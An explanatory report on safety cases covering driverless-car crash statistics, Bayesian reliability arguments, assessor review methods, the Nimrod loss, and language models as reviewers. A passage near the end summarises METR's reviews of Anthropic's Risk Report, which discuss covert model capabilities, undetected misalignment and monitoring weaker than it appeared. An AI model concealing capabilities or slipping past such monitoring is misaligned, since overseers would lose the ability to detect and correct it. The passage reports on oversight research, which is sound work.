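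Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, has the largest public record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US, found no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. In the same areas, excluding motorways, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 drivers per 100 million miles.

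At that rate, human drivers would have had an average of 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, and a one-in-three chance of having none. The failure-free formula therefore gives only about 67% confidence that Waymo's cars have a lower rate. Reaching 95% would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

According to Waymo's *Safety Impact* web page, the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in that distance. But Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, so the published totals cannot go into the failure-free formula. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

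### What driverless fleets have recorded

Crashes that injure people are far more common than fatal ones, so it takes fewer miles to compare autonomous cars with human drivers on injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 estimated for the average human driver in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The published figures imply three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

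Waymo calculated these rates itself, from crash reports that federal rules require. Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 such crashes, a rate per mile 68% lower than that of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars with modern safety features.

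These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do in these places. For example, Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises its benchmark to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, rather than 82%.

The human crash rate used as a benchmark matters more when a company compares cities. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, but 1.95 in Phoenix. A car with a rate of 3 would be safer than the average driver in San Francisco but more dangerous than the average one in Phoenix. Both averages include drunk and distracted drivers.

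Some of the reduction in injuries has nothing to do with driving skill. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to injure when they crashed. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag fired also fell by 82%.

The figures for smaller groups are less certain. Three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists, which is 1.19 times the human rate, but with so few crashes the true ratio could be from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later figures are clearer, with nine crashes that injured cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. The rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

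Other companies' cars may be much less safe than Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human Uber drivers, while Cruise's crashed more often. Most operators publish little or nothing about their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, such as the share that happen at junctions, which lets it cover every company that reports crashes. Such comparisons can reveal weaknesses in how the cars drive, but they cannot show whether the cars crash more often than people.

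In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey describes Waymo's cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale." That description seems about right for a record from one company in a few warm cities.

### How doubt adds to the failure rate

The engineers who build a larger safety case often want a single failure rate that they can use as if it were certain. Bloomfield and colleagues show how much an expert's doubt adds to that rate. Suppose an expert believes that a system's pfd is below y, but has a doubt of x that this is true. In the worst case, the pfd is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

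(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If an expert is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻⁴, the chance of failure on a given demand could still be as high as 0.0101, about a hundred times the claimed figure. Nearly all of this comes from the expert's 1% doubt, because if the claim is wrong, the system could fail on every demand.

Engineers sometimes argue that if they are very confident in 10⁻⁴, they can safely treat 10⁻³ as certain. Setting x + y − xy to 10⁻³ and y to 10⁻⁴ gives a doubt, x, of about 0.0009, so they need 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. To treat 10⁻⁵ as certain, they would need more than 99.999% confidence in a claim stronger than 10⁻⁵. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

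The worst case is pessimistic because a system that always fails would rarely get as far as a safety assessment. If the expert could show that the true chance of failure was at most 100 times the claimed 10⁻⁴, a 1% doubt about the claim would raise the overall chance to only 0.0002, but the expert would have to justify that limit too.

Doubt also raises the average when beliefs are less extreme. In the earlier example with a most likely pfd of 0.003, the less certain assessor had an average of 0.01. That belief follows a log-normal distribution, in which the average exceeds the most likely value by a factor of

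mean / mode = e^(3σ²/2)

where σ measures how widely the belief is spread. A σ of 0.9 gives a factor of about 3.4, and a σ of 1.2 gives nearly 9. An average of 0.01 is on the border between two safety integrity levels, the bands that industrial standards use to grade safety systems. Bloomfield and colleagues think this supports the habit among assessors of grading a system one level lower than the evidence suggests.

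Testing reduces the average mainly by ruling out the high values. If the less certain assessor saw 100 demands without a failure, the average would fall from 0.01 to about 0.0056, because a system with a pfd of 0.05 would almost certainly have failed by then, while one with a pfd of 0.001 would probably have passed.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

These calculations require a complete prior, which assigns a degree of belief to every possible failure rate. Few experts can supply one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the more realistic example of an assessor who can say only "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that leads to the most cautious conclusion after the tests, so the assessor does not have to invent the missing details.

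Bishop and colleagues apply this to an expert who is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.0005. The table shows the highest probability of failure on the next demand that fits the expert's beliefs. In the last two columns, the expert also thinks the system may have no faults.

| Demands without a failure | No belief in perfection | 50% chance of no faults | 90% chance of no faults |
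|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 |

In the first column, just 50 successes reduce the worst case by a factor of 18, because the expert's doubt was mostly about very bad systems, which would have failed early in the tests. With a uniform prior, the chance of failure after 50 successes would still be about 0.019.

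The values in the first column can never fall below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes, because the expert gave no reason to believe in a lower value. The values in the other columns can keep falling, because each success makes it more likely that the system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts will find it easier to argue that a simple, formally verified system may have no faults than to argue that a complex system has faults but hardly ever fails. The first argument could suit the shuttle's bumper sensor, but it would be hard to make for a learned pedestrian detector that misses 0.5% of the people in its test images.

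The chance of perfection also explains how aircraft can enter service without 115,000 years of tests. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, and it runs for n hours without a failure. Even in the worst case, the chance that it will run without failure is 98.7% for another n hours and 96.4% for another 10n hours. For an assessor with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance for another n hours is about 50%.

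Bloomfield and Rushby describe how early operation can justify later operation. On the first day, the assessor needs confidence only in the first few aircraft over the first few months. If nothing goes wrong, the hours flown count as further evidence and support a longer period with more aircraft. They suggest 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to start. If each stage is ten times as long as everything before it, five stages take the total past 10⁹ hours.

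This method still leaves most of the original doubt. If the assessor was 95% confident at the start, there could be nearly a 5% chance that the system has a critical fault and fails during the fleet's lifetime. That is far too high for an airliner, so the prior confidence has to be much higher than 95%. The first passengers also take on a risk that later passengers avoid. The method depends on monitoring in service, because the operator has to notice a failure before expanding further.

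Zhao and colleagues adapted conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. They imagine a company that aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, with a death rate of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. Before road testing, the company has confidence θ that it has achieved this, perhaps because a simple safety monitor backs up the learned system. After n miles without a death, its confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, with a rate below p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, is

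θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If θ is 90%, the company needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, a quarter of RAND's figure. If θ is 50%, it needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's. If θ is 10%, it needs 476 million.

The company was already 90% confident that its cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 69 million miles of driving raised its confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers by only five percentage points. If it had started at 95%, it would not have needed to drive at all. The evidence behind the prior therefore matters more than the road test, and Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to justify a strong enough prior for self-driving cars.

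By Zhao and colleagues' method, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. Under the worst-case prior, cars that meet the goal are then almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death is strong evidence that the company's cars do not meet it. Zhao and colleagues chose 10¹⁵ as an illustration. With 10¹², the requirement would be about 920 million miles, so the company would have to justify its choice of limit as well.

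The method is more useful where the target is less strict. For a robot that inspects offshore rigs, Zhao and colleagues consider a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, the robot would need about 830 miles without a failure to support the claim, compared with about 3,000 under RAND's method.

### How an update or a new city breaks the calculation

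All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. A fleet that drove 4 million miles a week would take 69 weeks to cover 275 million miles, and its developer would probably update the software many times in that time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software.

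Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. This is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but it cannot show that the next release is safe, and Waymo uses a separate safety case for that. Suppose the current release has one serious crash per 100 million miles, and there is a 1% chance that an update makes the rate a hundred times worse. The expected rate after the update is then

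0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 crashes per 100 million miles

A 1% doubt about the update has doubled the expected rate. The old record is still useful as part of the prior for the new release, but the developer needs other evidence that the update did no harm.

A simple safety monitor can make the old record more relevant after a software update. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if the monitor prevents most accidents and updates don't change it, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant. However, an update could change the situations the monitor has to handle. If new software made the shuttle drive closer to parked vans, the bumper sensor would have less time to react to someone stepping out.

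Zhao and colleagues consider models of a car's improvement over time useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether the car is safe, because the latest update may have broken the trend and nobody would know until the next failure. They studied 528 occasions over 51 months on which control of a Waymo test car passed to its human driver. Their best models predicted a typical distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next one.

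Moving to a new city can expose the cars to conditions they have rarely driven in. Waymo's five reported areas have little snow, and its published comparison excludes motorways, so its 271.3 million miles are weak evidence about safety on snow or motorways. Another billion miles in Phoenix would add little evidence about snow. Suppose the cars have one serious crash per 100 million miles in their present cities, and then move to a city where 5% of driving is on snow. If their crash rate on snow were a hundred times higher, their overall rate there would be about six times higher, even if their rate on clear roads stayed the same.

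Even within one city, miles are not fully independent. If a car drives the same dry street a thousand times in one afternoon, the last 999 trips add little evidence to the first. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to such cases. In its example of a self-driving car, confidence can approach certainty after a few failures, although the car has to drive much further if the failures are consecutive. One explanation is that an unbroken run of successes may come from unchanging conditions, while isolated failures show that the tests were varied enough to expose problems.

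The calculations also assume that testers notice every failure. If they miss one failure in ten at random, 4,602 apparent successes support a pfd of 1.1 × 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻³. Always missing the same kind of failure is much worse. For example, Waymo does not count crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed by braking suddenly and causing two others to collide. This makes the comparison with human drivers fair, because police records of human crashes leave out such vehicles too. But a safety case that relied on this count would omit a danger that the car creates for other people.

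### Simulated tests

Developers can run far more tests in simulation than any fleet could drive. They can put each new release through the same simulated situations overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that developers of some autonomous systems could test the complete system this way, if they were highly confident that the simulation was realistic.

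Simulation can also add to what developers learn from real driving by estimating what a test car would have done if a human had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports both simulated and real collisions from 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators. Including the simulated collisions is more informative because a skilled operator could otherwise make a poor system look safe.

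Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The results suggest that the system avoids many of the errors that kill people. They are weaker evidence about its overall death rate, because every crash came from human driving, so the set could not include crashes that only a machine would cause, such as one due to a corrupted map. The engineers also had to assume how the other driver would have reacted when Waymo's system behaved differently from the driver it replaced.

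To validate a simulator, engineers can run the same situations in simulation and in reality and compare the results. If the shuttle needs 8 metres to stop on a wet road and the simulator predicts 6, thousands of simulated wet-road stops would all be wrong in the same way. Engineers also need to check the simulated sensor data, because a pedestrian detector may do well on clean computer-generated images and badly on real ones with dirt and glare. Accurate simulated braking does not show that the sensor data is realistic, so they have to validate the simulator separately for each kind of claim it supports.

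Doubt about the simulator limits what simulated tests can show. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a simulator is realistic enough, and would be only 50% confident in the car if it were not. Even if endless simulated driving made the assessor certain of the car's safety in the first case, overall confidence could not exceed

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%

To raise this limit, the developer has to compare the simulator with more real events. This is hardest for the most serious crashes, because there are few real ones and nobody can stage them with real people.

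## How assessors review a case

A developer may offer brake tests, simulated crashes and millions of miles of driving as evidence, but someone else has to decide whether that evidence justifies the top claim. In Britain, an independent safety assessor (ISA) often does this. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) covers what these assessors need to decide before they start.

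### Deciding how closely to look

Assessors rarely have time to check everything, so they have to match their effort to the risk. The ISA guidance bases the amount of effort on how likely the safety case is to contain a serious error and how much harm the system could do at worst. It does not use the developer's own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If the campus shuttle's safety case put the risk near zero and the assessor skimmed it for that reason, the assessor could easily miss a mistake that made the estimate too low.

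Errors are more likely when the technology is new, the system is complex or the developer has produced weak cases before. Developers may also make mistakes because they have never built such a system, or because they have built many and become complacent.

The assessor then chooses the review's coverage (how many strands of the argument to examine) and its depth (how far to follow each strand towards the evidence). These choices matter because safety cases can be huge. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar et al., 2025) mentions an air traffic control system whose case may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 supporting documents. If 8 of 400 documents contained a serious flaw, an assessor who opened 40 at random would have a 43% chance of missing all 8. It is better to start with the documents that the top claim depends on most.

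Assessors also have to recognize when they lack the expertise to judge part of a case. Someone who understands brakes but not machine learning should bring in a specialist for the shuttle's detection trial. Assessors have to plan for late changes too. They may comment on drafts, but their verdict applies only to the final version, and a serious problem found then leaves the developer little time to fix it.

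### Reading the argument before judging it

Tim Kelly set out a four-stage review procedure in 2007, and SCSC adopted it in the GSN standard. The stages go from easiest to hardest, and each depends on the ones before it.

In the first stage, the assessor identifies the claims, the context, the reasoning and the evidence, and works out how they connect. This is quick if the developer has drawn a clear diagram. If the argument is scattered through hundreds of pages, the assessor has to do what Kelly calls "industrial archaeology". Yu and colleagues warn that reviewers who spend their effort on this may comment only on the presentation and never get to the reasoning.

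In the second stage, the assessor checks the case's structure for circular arguments, unsupported claims, and evidence with no clear purpose. In the shuttle's case, this would find the undeveloped claim about the bumper sensor. Software or the author can do much of this work. In *The Argument is Ready for Review*, Spriggs (2012) began a checklist for reviewers of GSN arguments and advised authors always to use it themselves.

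In the third stage, the assessor checks whether the argument includes enough detail for an outsider to understand it. Developers often assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. For example, the shuttle's engineers may all know that "daylight" excludes the hour after sunrise, but an assessor could read the word differently and approve trips in low sun.

Only in the fourth stage does the assessor criticise the argument itself, by asking whether the premises are enough to establish each conclusion. The GSN standard lists six attributes to consider. Applied to the shuttle, they lead to questions like these:

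| Attribute | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do the premises cover the whole conclusion? | The trial used standing adults, but the claim is about all pedestrians |
| Dependency | Could one fault undermine several premises? | The same faulty instrument measured both stopping distances |
| Definition | Are the terms clear? | Nobody has defined "sufficiently low" |
| Directness | Is the evidence about the property itself? | A measured stopping distance is more direct than the brake supplier's good reputation |
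| Relevance | Does the evidence apply to this system? | The brake tests used an older software release |
| Robustness | How much could the evidence change before the conclusion failed? | The stopping distance could double from 6 metres before it reached the detection range |

The assessor should ask such questions about one step at a time. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes Michael Holloway and Kimberly Wasson's method for doing this, called iTest. The reviewer isolates a single step and asks whether it is worded properly, whether its premises are acceptable, whether its reasoning is acceptable, and whether accepting the conclusion is justified. The question about reasoning is the easiest to skip, because a reviewer who believes both the premises and the conclusion may not notice that the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

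### Examining the evidence

Kelly's procedure concentrates on the argument. Two methods published in April 2026 for automated driving give more guidance on evidence.

Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing a Safety Case*, work from the bottom up, scoring each claim for two kinds of support. Procedural support means that the company has specified a suitable process, and implementation support means that it can show it followed that process. They score the status of each piece of evidence separately. The shuttle company might have an excellent written procedure for brake tests but no records from the last three months, which would earn a high score for procedure and a low one for implementation. A single score for brake testing would hide the difference, and the company would not know whether to rewrite the procedure or enforce it.

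Schnelle and colleagues intend the scores mainly to help a company decide what to improve, and they do not consider the method conclusive on its own. Adding up the scores would have the same problem as averaging, because a high total could hide one unsupported claim among 49 well-supported ones.

*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) proposes a three-stage method. Reviewers assess the argument by tracing it to safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and they use a structured process to evaluate the quality of the evidence. The method is meant for repeated use during development, when gaps are still cheap to fix. Wagner has used it on cases from several developers.

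A reviewer can quickly find missing claims by comparing a new case with one that has already been reviewed. If the reference case had a branch for people hidden by the front of the vehicle, the reviewer would see that the shuttle's case had none. But the comparison won't reveal a hazard that is also missing from the reference case, and it may encourage developers to copy the reference argument without checking that it suits their vehicle. It would therefore work best alongside Kelly's fourth stage, with Schnelle and colleagues' scores used for the evidence at the bottom of the argument.

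### Looking for counter-evidence and recording a verdict

Because all these methods start from what the developer chose to include, an assessor also has to look for omissions, such as failed tests, complaints from operators and accidents involving similar vehicles. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends appointing challengers, some of them from outside the company, whose job is to find flaws. It also suggests that they prioritize doubts by how much each could reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it could break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. The doubt raised by the shuttle's missing trial with children would rank near the top on all four criteria, because it is serious, plausible and easy to test.

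According to the ISA guidance, assessors should then justify their own verdict with argument and evidence so that others can check it. A sentencing statement, as in Assurance 2.0, is one way to do this. The client may comment on the draft report but may not veto it or require changes. The plan should also let assessors take a serious concern to someone more senior than their usual contact, which matters most when that contact has a launch date to meet.

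### How experts judge the same system

Even with a good procedure, assessors can disagree about the same system. Bloomfield and colleagues tested this in 2007 with 12 experts from several European countries. All were familiar with safety systems, and some had many years of experience developing and assessing them.

The experts judged a safety function from a public case study by a European nuclear research project. They gave their judgements in four phases, the first after a 20-minute presentation. For the second, each expert could ask for more information and received it individually. For the third, the whole group saw everything anyone had asked for. In the last phase, the experts could discuss their decisions with one another.

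Three of the 12 were doubters, who gave the system a very high failure rate. The others, as a group, were about 90% confident that the system met safety integrity level 2 or better, which means a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.01. Yet their beliefs implied an average pfd of 0.01, the boundary between level 2 and level 1.

The remaining 10% explains the difference. If the pfd averages 0.003 when the system meets the level, it must average about 0.07 when the system does not, to give an overall average of 0.01. Reporting only "90% confident" would hide that the experts thought the system might be more than twenty times worse.

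The verdict could also depend on who was on the panel. A panel of three picked at random from these 12 experts would have had a 38% chance of including no doubter. Nobody knew the system's true failure rate, so the doubters may have been wrong. Even so, a panel should record a minority view and the reasons for it, because an agreed figure could hide both.

The experiment was small and used a single system. Bloomfield and colleagues used it mainly to support their choice of a skewed distribution for expert beliefs, and they do not report how the experts' estimates changed between phases. The experiment therefore cannot show whether discussion made the estimates more accurate, or even brought them closer together.

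### What practitioners do

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and had an average of 16 years' experience in the field. All 19 relied on review by peers or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists, often based on standards such as UL 4600. Only five described checking the argument step by step, which is the hardest part of Kelly's procedure and probably the most useful.

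One participant thought the profession puts "probably more store" in peer review than it should. That seems a reasonable worry if many reviews check only grammar and notation. The main obstacle to assessing confidence is the extra work, which thirteen participants named as a barrier. Some said it was hard to justify to managers with a schedule to keep. Twelve participants complained of inadequate guidance.

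Defeaters were popular, but participants did not know when to stop looking for new ones or whether to leave resolved ones in the finished case. Some feared that readers new to the method would take a long list of doubts as a sign of a bad system.

Calculated confidence was much less popular. Thirteen participants viewed it negatively and one positively. Only two had used it on a real system. One objection was that people trust numbers in engineering, so an unreliable figure may be worse than none. Another was that two experts could enter quite different numbers, and nobody would know which to believe. Eleven of the critics had never used these methods on a real system, so their opinions are better evidence of why people avoid the methods than of how well they work.

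Seventeen of the 19 participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects. Fourteen had used the results to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system, but only six had used them to support a decision to deploy a system. The researchers recruited participants from their own professional networks, and only five had ever approved a case, so regulators may see things differently.

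### The Nimrod case and the charge of paper safety

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the official inquiry's finding that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

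Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a form to fill in.

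That assumption is an example of confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe. It affected the independent adviser as well as the authors. An outside reviewer who shares the authors' starting belief will read a weak argument generously, and appointing one may even make things worse if everyone else becomes less careful.

In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that military safety cases had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He listed their faults, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from operators, and audits that checked only the process. The inquiry had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name might prompt teams to start from the dangers, but it would not stop them from treating the case as a form to fill in.

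Other critics think the problem goes beyond one bad case. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases may do harm beyond their cost. She reasoned that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think so, whereas people doing hazard analysis look for ways it could hurt someone.

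Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that most of Leveson's conclusions are sensible, but that experienced practitioners already accept them and mature regulatory systems such as Britain's have mostly put them into practice. The Nimrod is awkward for this reply because it was British. Wilkinson could answer that the military system was not mature, and Haddon-Cave did say it had "lost its way". Even so, Britain's long tradition of safety cases did not keep one part of its government from writing bad ones.

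In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think the criticism that developers always wait until the end of development to write a safety case rests on a false premise, but they take confirmation bias seriously. Reviewers can apply most of the remedies for this bias. For example, they can argue that the system is unsafe, which is how BlackBerry QNX found its problems.

### Whether safety cases work

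There is very little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though such evidence would be the best argument for them. Sujan (2016) notes that many industries accept them as a way to show that a company manages risk properly, but cites studies that found a lack of evidence that they work as a regulatory tool. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes".

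Wilkinson points out that it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented an accident, because major accidents are rare and many other things influence them. For example, many other things influenced the fall in British offshore accidents after Piper Alpha. Habli and colleagues add that few companies would pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without.

They also argue that researchers should compare safety cases with alternatives, such as standards that specify exactly what to do, rather than ask the usual question of whether safety cases have an effect. A safety case always has some effect, if only because it costs money that the company could have spent on other safety work. They also recommend studying how a safety case is supposed to help, because that is easier to observe than accidents.

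Writing the argument may help engineers understand their system better, or it may mainly produce documents for the regulator. In the first case, researchers who followed a project should see engineers change the design because of gaps in the argument. In the second, they should see most of the writing happen after the design is fixed, with few changes as a result. The QNX problems fit the first pattern and the Nimrod fits the second, so the answer probably depends on how a company does the work. A study of many ordinary projects could show which pattern is more common.

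Reviewing would be easier to test than safety cases as a whole. Researchers could plant known flaws in a case, such as a missing hazard or an outdated test report, and count how many each reviewer found and how many false alarms each raised. Researchers could then calculate an error rate without waiting for an accident.

### Language models as reviewers

If careful review takes too much work, a language model might do some of it. Yu and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They collected published GSN cases from healthcare, cars and computing, including one for Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, and converted them into structured text. They asked each model to review the cases against Kelly's four stages, list and explain problems, suggest improvements, and rate each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed).

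Yu and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt for having language models review assurance cases. The simplest gave the model the case and a description of the review stage. The second added steps to follow, and the third also included an example of a human review. They judged the results on coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they sometimes made things up or gave advice too general to help a developer. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still needed.

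That conclusion may not hold for newer models, which are far more capable. The choice of measures is a more lasting problem, because a review can be coherent, useful and informative about nine small flaws and still miss the one that would kill someone. These scores therefore cannot replace an error rate on planted flaws. The models were also given only the text of the argument, not the evidence it cites. A model given the reference "Brake test report, section 4" but not the report itself could not detect that the tests used the wrong software.

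Habli and colleagues raise a different concern about automation in general. If safety cases work by making engineers think harder about their system, a tool that does the thinking for them could produce the document without that benefit. This is less of a worry when a model reviews a case than when it writes one, as long as the engineers themselves have to answer the objections it generates.

Language models could also supply the numbers that human experts find hard to give. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a version in which language models replace all the experts. Anyone can repeat this process and read the reasoning behind each number, which is rarely possible with a human panel.

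But an estimate can be repeatable and still wrong. Models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people with different backgrounds. The estimates also have to be very precise. In a fragment of a safety case with just seven components, the study found that 95% confidence in the top claim needs about 99.3% confidence in each component. At 98% each, confidence in the top claim would be only 87%. To check that a model can tell 99.3% from 98%, researchers would need about a thousand similar questions with known answers, and few kinds of safety question have that many. Of a thousand questions, the model should get about 7 wrong at 99.3% confidence and 20 wrong at 98%.

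### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review of the assessment by the company's own model, Claude. Claude may well find errors, but it is not an independent reviewer, because part of the report is about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

That part argues that there is little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The seventh, that the company has considered enough kinds of threat, corresponds to the claim in the shuttle's assurance case that the hazard log is complete.

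METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A test that would give much the same result whether or not a model was misaligned scores close to zero on Good's measure, however reassuring the result.

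This verdict is consistent. An assessor could reject the shuttle's argument about detecting pedestrians and still approve a trial at 2 km/h, because the shuttle can hardly hurt anyone at that speed, but the approval would not extend to 15 km/h. Similarly, METR's agreement gives little reassurance about a more capable model, whereas a sound argument about safeguards might have applied to that model too.

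The review also had limits as an independent assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic could veto the review, which the ISA guidance would not allow, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

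METR had more access for a second review, which covered the section on AI systems that automate research. It saw extensive private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. In February, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would have omitted the finding about the threshold.

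## When further evidence stops changing the judgement

An assessor who doubts a safety claim can ask the developer for more evidence. If the campus shuttle's bumper sensor has detected an object in all 4,600 of its tests, the assessor could ask for another 4,600, but they would cost as much as the first set and might not change the verdict. In larger projects, evidence can be very expensive. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004) reports that engineers spent 100 person-years on the safety assurance of a French railway system with about 20,000 lines of code, or one person-year for every 200 lines.

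### What the SEI researchers say about stopping

Goodenough and colleagues argued in 2012 that a test is irrelevant if it eliminates no defeater. In their example of a claim about a system's probability of failure on demand, 15,000 successful tests eliminate a defeater. Another 15,000 add no Baconian confidence (the count of eliminated defeaters), because "once a defeater has been eliminated, no additional evidence is necessary".

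In 2013 Goodenough and colleagues said that a successful test is meaningless until the developer knows which doubt it removes. People can always raise more doubts, so the developer has to stop looking for them at some point. Goodenough and colleagues break each doubt into more specific ones until they decide that no further doubt is credible, so extending the argument would not increase confidence. In their keypad example, they answer the doubt that the expert review was deficient with the claim that it followed accepted practice. They stop there because they have no doubt about that claim, but a reviewer who knew that the experts had rushed the job might disagree.

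They compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis, which never finds every hazard. They think developers can at best find as many defeaters as is reasonable and practicable.

Because the method counts doubts, it can give the same credit for very different amounts of evidence. Graydon reproduces an example from the SEI's 2015 report, in which showing that a system's pfd is below 0.001 with 99% statistical confidence takes 4,603 tests without a failure. The example splits the doubt about these tests into two defeaters, a failure in the first 4,100 and a failure in the remaining 503. Each set of successes eliminates one defeater, but by the failure-free formula, the first 4,100 raise confidence from 0.1% to 98.3%, and the other 503 raise it to 99.0%.

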